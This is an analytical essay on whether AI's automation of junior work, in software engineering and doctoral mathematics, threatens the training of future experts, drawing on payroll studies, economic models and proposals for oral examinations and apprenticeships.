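Universities had begun to separate teaching from research long before AI could prove theorems. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) describes their growing reliance on mathematicians with doctorates in full-time teaching posts outside the tenure track. Of the research postdocs it followed, 9 percent had moved into full-time jobs outside the tenure track. If a department of 50 replaced its retiring professors with such teachers, after twenty years it might still employ 50 mathematicians but pay only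 ten to do research, and official job counts would show no change.

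## Does automating beginners' work cut off the supply of experts?

When a mathematics department replaces retiring professors with full-time teachers, it hurts the next generation of researchers rather than the professors. Software engineers with jobs can likewise do well while companies stop hiring beginners. The three main views of automation have different implications for beginners. If automating expert tasks lowers the barrier to entry, beginners should find it easier to enter the field. If the remaining tasks become more valuable, employers will need people who can do them, and someone will have to train those people. If partial automation is only a stage, AI may learn the expert's work before today's beginners would have.

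### How beginners pay for their training

Junior engineers fix small bugs and write tests, and junior lawyers review documents. This work is useful to the employer, and doing it alongside experienced people teaches beginners tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down. Training beginners takes up experts' time, and the employer cannot keep the whole benefit because a trained engineer can move to a competitor or ask for a raise. Beginners therefore cover much of the cost of their training by doing useful work for modest pay.

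Automation can break this exchange, as Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In Ide's model, beginners have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, because a lender cannot repossess it. Their work is all they can offer in return for training, and automation makes that work less valuable.

In an invented example, training an engineer takes two years and $30,000 of an expert's time each year. The employer later gains $40,000 from her before she leaves, or $20,000 for each year of training. Then

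highest salary the employer can afford = value of her work − cost of the expert's time + later gain.

| Each year of training | Before AI | AI does simple work cheaply | AI does simple work for almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the beginner's work | $100,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the expert's time | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Later gain to the employer | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
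| Highest affordable salary | $90,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

In the last column, the beginner would have to pay the employer $10,000 a year. That might be a good investment if training raised her pay for decades, but few people could afford it.

Ide also finds that automation can slow the spread of expertise without reducing the number of junior jobs. Suppose the ten best engineers in a city each train four beginners. AI then halves the number of beginners each of them needs, and weaker engineers hire the rest. Just as many beginners have jobs, but only 20 instead of 40 learn from the best engineers, so fewer well-trained engineers will later train others. Output rises at first and then grows more slowly. Expertise spreads faster if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but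 there is little direct evidence on who trains whom.

### Learning from tasks that are slightly too hard

AI can also affect learning by making tasks easier. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models workers who gain skill by doing tasks that require more skill than they have. For example, an engineer with a skill of 5 struggles at first with a task that requires 6, then improves. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, she does the task well immediately but learns nothing from it. Someone with a skill of 3 can now compete for the job and learn from it, but only up to 4.

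In the model, a beginner cannot accept lower pay in return for harder tasks, because employers assign tasks to maximise current output and workers cannot enforce a promise of instructive work. Beginners can only choose an occupation that teaches more.

Althoff and Reichardt project that average skill will fall as AI simplifies work. In their moderate scenario, average wages still rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24 percent. The rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent when the model includes higher AI adoption costs for less skilled workers. These projections show that less skill need not mean lower pay. A shortage of experts arises only if the work left to people still requires skills they can no longer acquire.

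### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms.

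The updated version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), follows a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It compares young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with people of the same age in the other three fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

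Employers mainly hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in the most exposed occupations, by at least as much as in the least exposed ones, whereas mass dismissals would have raised it. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at many software companies.

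Young software developers follow the same pattern. Their employment fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Sivan that summarises the original study. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, shows large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, smaller declines for the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. For a time, young developers' base pay grew slightly faster than older developers', perhaps because companies cut the lowest-paid junior jobs. Autor and Thompson's theory predicted lower pay for junior engineers and possibly more jobs, but neither has appeared in the payroll records so far.

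Brynjolfsson and colleagues also analysed data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of Claude use that involved delegating tasks was one standard deviation higher. Collaborative use showed no such link. Young workers' employment also fell most sharply in the American states that used Claude most. Both findings suggest that AI is a cause of the fall, though neither proves it.

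### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

The payroll study measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Of more than 280,000 American firms, 10,433 were adopters, and the paper uses LinkedIn résumés to compare their staffing with that of the other firms.

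Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and non-adopters from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment kept growing. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall in junior employment, since fewer juniors left than before and only slightly more were promoted. The fall was largest among juniors from middle-ranking universities.

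The effect across all firms is smaller than 9 percent because adopters account for only about 16 percent of employment in the data. If they also employ about 16 percent of juniors, and other firms did not change their hiring, the loss is about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs.

The result seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helps the least experienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the difference to experiments giving everyone the same task, while juniors in real firms specialise in the simple tasks that AI takes over. Their analysis of job advertisements supports this. Tasks that AI can do disappeared from junior advertisements at adopting firms, but senior tasks did not measurably move into junior jobs. This is a bad sign for training, because harder tasks could have taught the remaining juniors more.

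An experiment with managers suggests that harder tasks would also protect junior jobs. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. But the choice was hypothetical, and an employer that wants judgement may prefer to hire someone experienced.

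Swedish employers show a similar pattern. ProMarket reports that the employers most exposed to AI are failing to replace juniors who leave, rather than laying off juniors in large numbers. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study in which Lodefalk and colleagues estimate that employment of Swedes aged 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5 percent in relative terms within the same employers.

### Other possible causes

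The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggest that rising interest rates could explain the fall in young workers' employment instead. Others point to overhiring by technology companies, the tax rule on developers' salaries, remote work or the pandemic's damage to education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls or leaving out groups of workers. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The starting figure varies because the tests use two samples of firms.

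| Possible cause | Test | Gap before the test | Gap after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates | 17.9 points | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | Control for how often advertisements offer it | 17.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Overhiring and the tax rule | Leave out computer occupations | 19.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Overhiring and the tax rule | Leave out technology firms | 19.3 points | 16.6 points |
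| Education | Control for the share of graduates in each occupation | 17.9 points | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and education | Control for all three | 17.9 points | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

The reply on interest rates is fairly good, since the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office work.

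The general pattern holds even without computer occupations. But this does not explain why companies hired fewer young software engineers. Overhiring and the tax rule may be the reasons, even if AI explains the job losses in other occupations.

Controlling for education roughly halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations, and the data cannot show which is right. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less skilled, in which case the estimate without the control overstates AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

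The decline also began before AI was widely used. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others during the early pandemic and have lost about 30 since mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the decline up to November 2022 only reversed the pandemic gain, and that the remaining 17 points came afterwards. According to the notes to the dashboard, however, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest controls, and earlier falls probably had other causes.

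The decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found starts even sooner, in early 2023, when AI could do little junior work unaided. They suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of better AI. They also found that higher interest rates did not affect juniors at adopting firms differently from juniors elsewhere.

### Studies that find less harm

ADP's clients are not representative of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the two sources are nearly the same for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Most software engineers work in the kinds of business where the gaps are similar, so the survey's small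 national gap offers little reassurance about them.

Other studies give reason to doubt that AI is the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but unrelated to whether firms encouraged AI use. Johnston and Makridis found that American sectors more exposed to AI gained employment up to 2024. Tucker's study of Census data found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may have begun earlier.

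Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Steele and Cruz explain that remote work makes juniors costlier to train, and that the jobs suited to it are often the ones AI can do (the correlation is 0.7). In the training example, an employer could stop hiring either because remote work raises the cost of the expert's time or because AI lowers the value of the beginner's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement may come from the data.

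Steele and Cruz add that the firms in the Ramp study that spent the most on AI expanded mainly in entry-level roles. Many of these roles were in sales and customer service, so the study is weak evidence about engineers.

Companies have hired fewer young software engineers, and AI has probably contributed since 2024, but nobody has established how much. The evidence fits Gans's model of protected senior jobs, in which a job becomes harder to enter but stays valuable for those who hold it.

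### The doctoral problem that AI can solve

A research mathematician's training depends on a different kind of beginner's task. A supervisor traditionally gives a doctoral student an open problem within the student's reach. Solving it teaches the student to do research, shows that she can, and adds something to the subject. AI can now solve many of these problems before a student does.

*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a doctoral student's essay from March, advises anyone whose thesis problem AI solves to learn from the solution and choose a harder problem, and to repeat this until AI fails. The student expected AI to produce work at the level of many doctoral theses by 2030. AI passed that level within months, and the advice now looks weaker. If a beginner can learn from problems up to a difficulty of 5 and AI can solve everything up to 8, every problem still open is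 too hard for the beginner to learn from.

A beginner can still learn by proving something that AI has already proved, as students do with textbook exercises. The essayist did not use AI on the questions that interested him most because he still needed the training.

A junior engineer's output helps pay for training, so the employer loses that contribution when the work is automated. Universities don't sell their mathematics students' theorems. They support the students through grants and fellowships, or pay them to teach undergraduates. Automating a thesis problem therefore doesn't directly remove the money for training, but it does remove the student's credit for solving it and makes the thesis poor evidence of ability.

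Automating beginners' work may also discourage people from starting. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that talented students may decide there is no future in graduate mathematics, but insists that departments should not lie to them or appeal to nostalgia. The MIT survey, in which most young mathematicians said they had become less likely to stay in academia, suggests the risk is real.

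### Training and examining without relying on papers

*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses what programmes should assess when AI can produce mathematics that reads fluently whether or not it is correct. Problem sets and dissertations no longer show what a student understands. Under the paper's standard, students may use tools but must take responsibility for the mathematics, as they would with help from another person.

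Etingof and Gerovitch would judge doctoral students much as they would job applicants, and would use more oral examinations and joint work. Students would have to answer unexpected questions about a proof, so submitting a correct one would not be enough. They also outline research labs where people think about problems together and use AI with careful checking. A beginner there could learn by watching experts reject bad ideas, which finished proofs leave out.

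*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* proposes an apprenticeship in looking after the discipline. Students would still solve problems independently, but programmes would treat much of what now counts as service as central to becoming a mathematician.

But more examination can get in the way of learning. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, stresses that students need to ask questions and make mistakes without feeling that every conversation is a test. A student may be less willing to reveal what she doesn't understand if her supervisor has to certify her ability from their conversations. Departments could avoid this by having different people teach and examine.

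The proposals also take staff time. If two examiners spend an hour with each of 30 students, an oral examination takes 60 hours of staff time. Marking a written examination takes 10 hours at 20 minutes a script. Universities would need to fund the oral examinations just as the falling cost of proving theorems gives them a reason to cut research posts.

Software companies could use the same method by having juniors predict what a change will do, find planted faults or repair a system by hand before they see the AI's answer. Juniors would learn from these exercises, but would not produce the output that used to pay for their training. By Ide's reasoning, training loans or subsidies would address that funding problem more directly.

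### A pause in hiring or a shortage of experts

A fall in junior hiring takes years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 40 leave each year. It hires 40 beginners each year, and each needs five years to become an expert. If hiring then falls by half, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for five years, then falls by 20 a year.

| Years after hiring falls | Experts if hiring recovers after two years | Experts if hiring stays at half |
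|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 960 | 960 |
| 15 | 960 | 800 |

If engineers take about five years to become senior, the cuts that began in 2023 will start to show in senior employment in 2028. Stable senior employment is therefore not yet evidence that the supply of experts is safe.

Whether 800 experts are too few depends on how much expert work is left for people. If AI is doing a fifth of it by then, 800 are enough. The signs of a shortage differ from the signs of an adequate supply.

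| What to watch | Temporary fall in hiring | Lasting shortage of experts | Less need for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring | Recovers as firms learn what AI cannot do or borrowing gets cheaper | Stays low although senior posts are hard to fill | Stays low |
| Pay of experienced staff | Changes little | Rises faster than in similar professions | Stalls or falls |
| Time to fill senior posts | Changes little | Lengthens | Shortens |
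| Juniors' progress | As fast as before | Slower, because their tasks teach them less | Matters less to employers |

Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the fall could be temporary if firms have overestimated how soon AI will do junior work. In a model by Friebel and colleagues, which Ide describes, firms freeze hiring, and the balance of junior and senior staff then swings back and forth. But rising pay for senior engineers might not end a shortage quickly, because it makes their time more expensive and gives competitors more reason to poach the people a company trains. Each company may therefore wait for others to do the training.

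Pay will be a poor signal of a shortage in mathematics, because university salaries mostly follow fixed scales. There are also far more candidates than permanent academic posts. If only about 30 percent of people with doctorates reach such a post, the number of doctorates could fall by more than half before universities ran out of applicants. The most able students may leave first, since they have the best alternatives, and a count of applicants would not reveal that loss.
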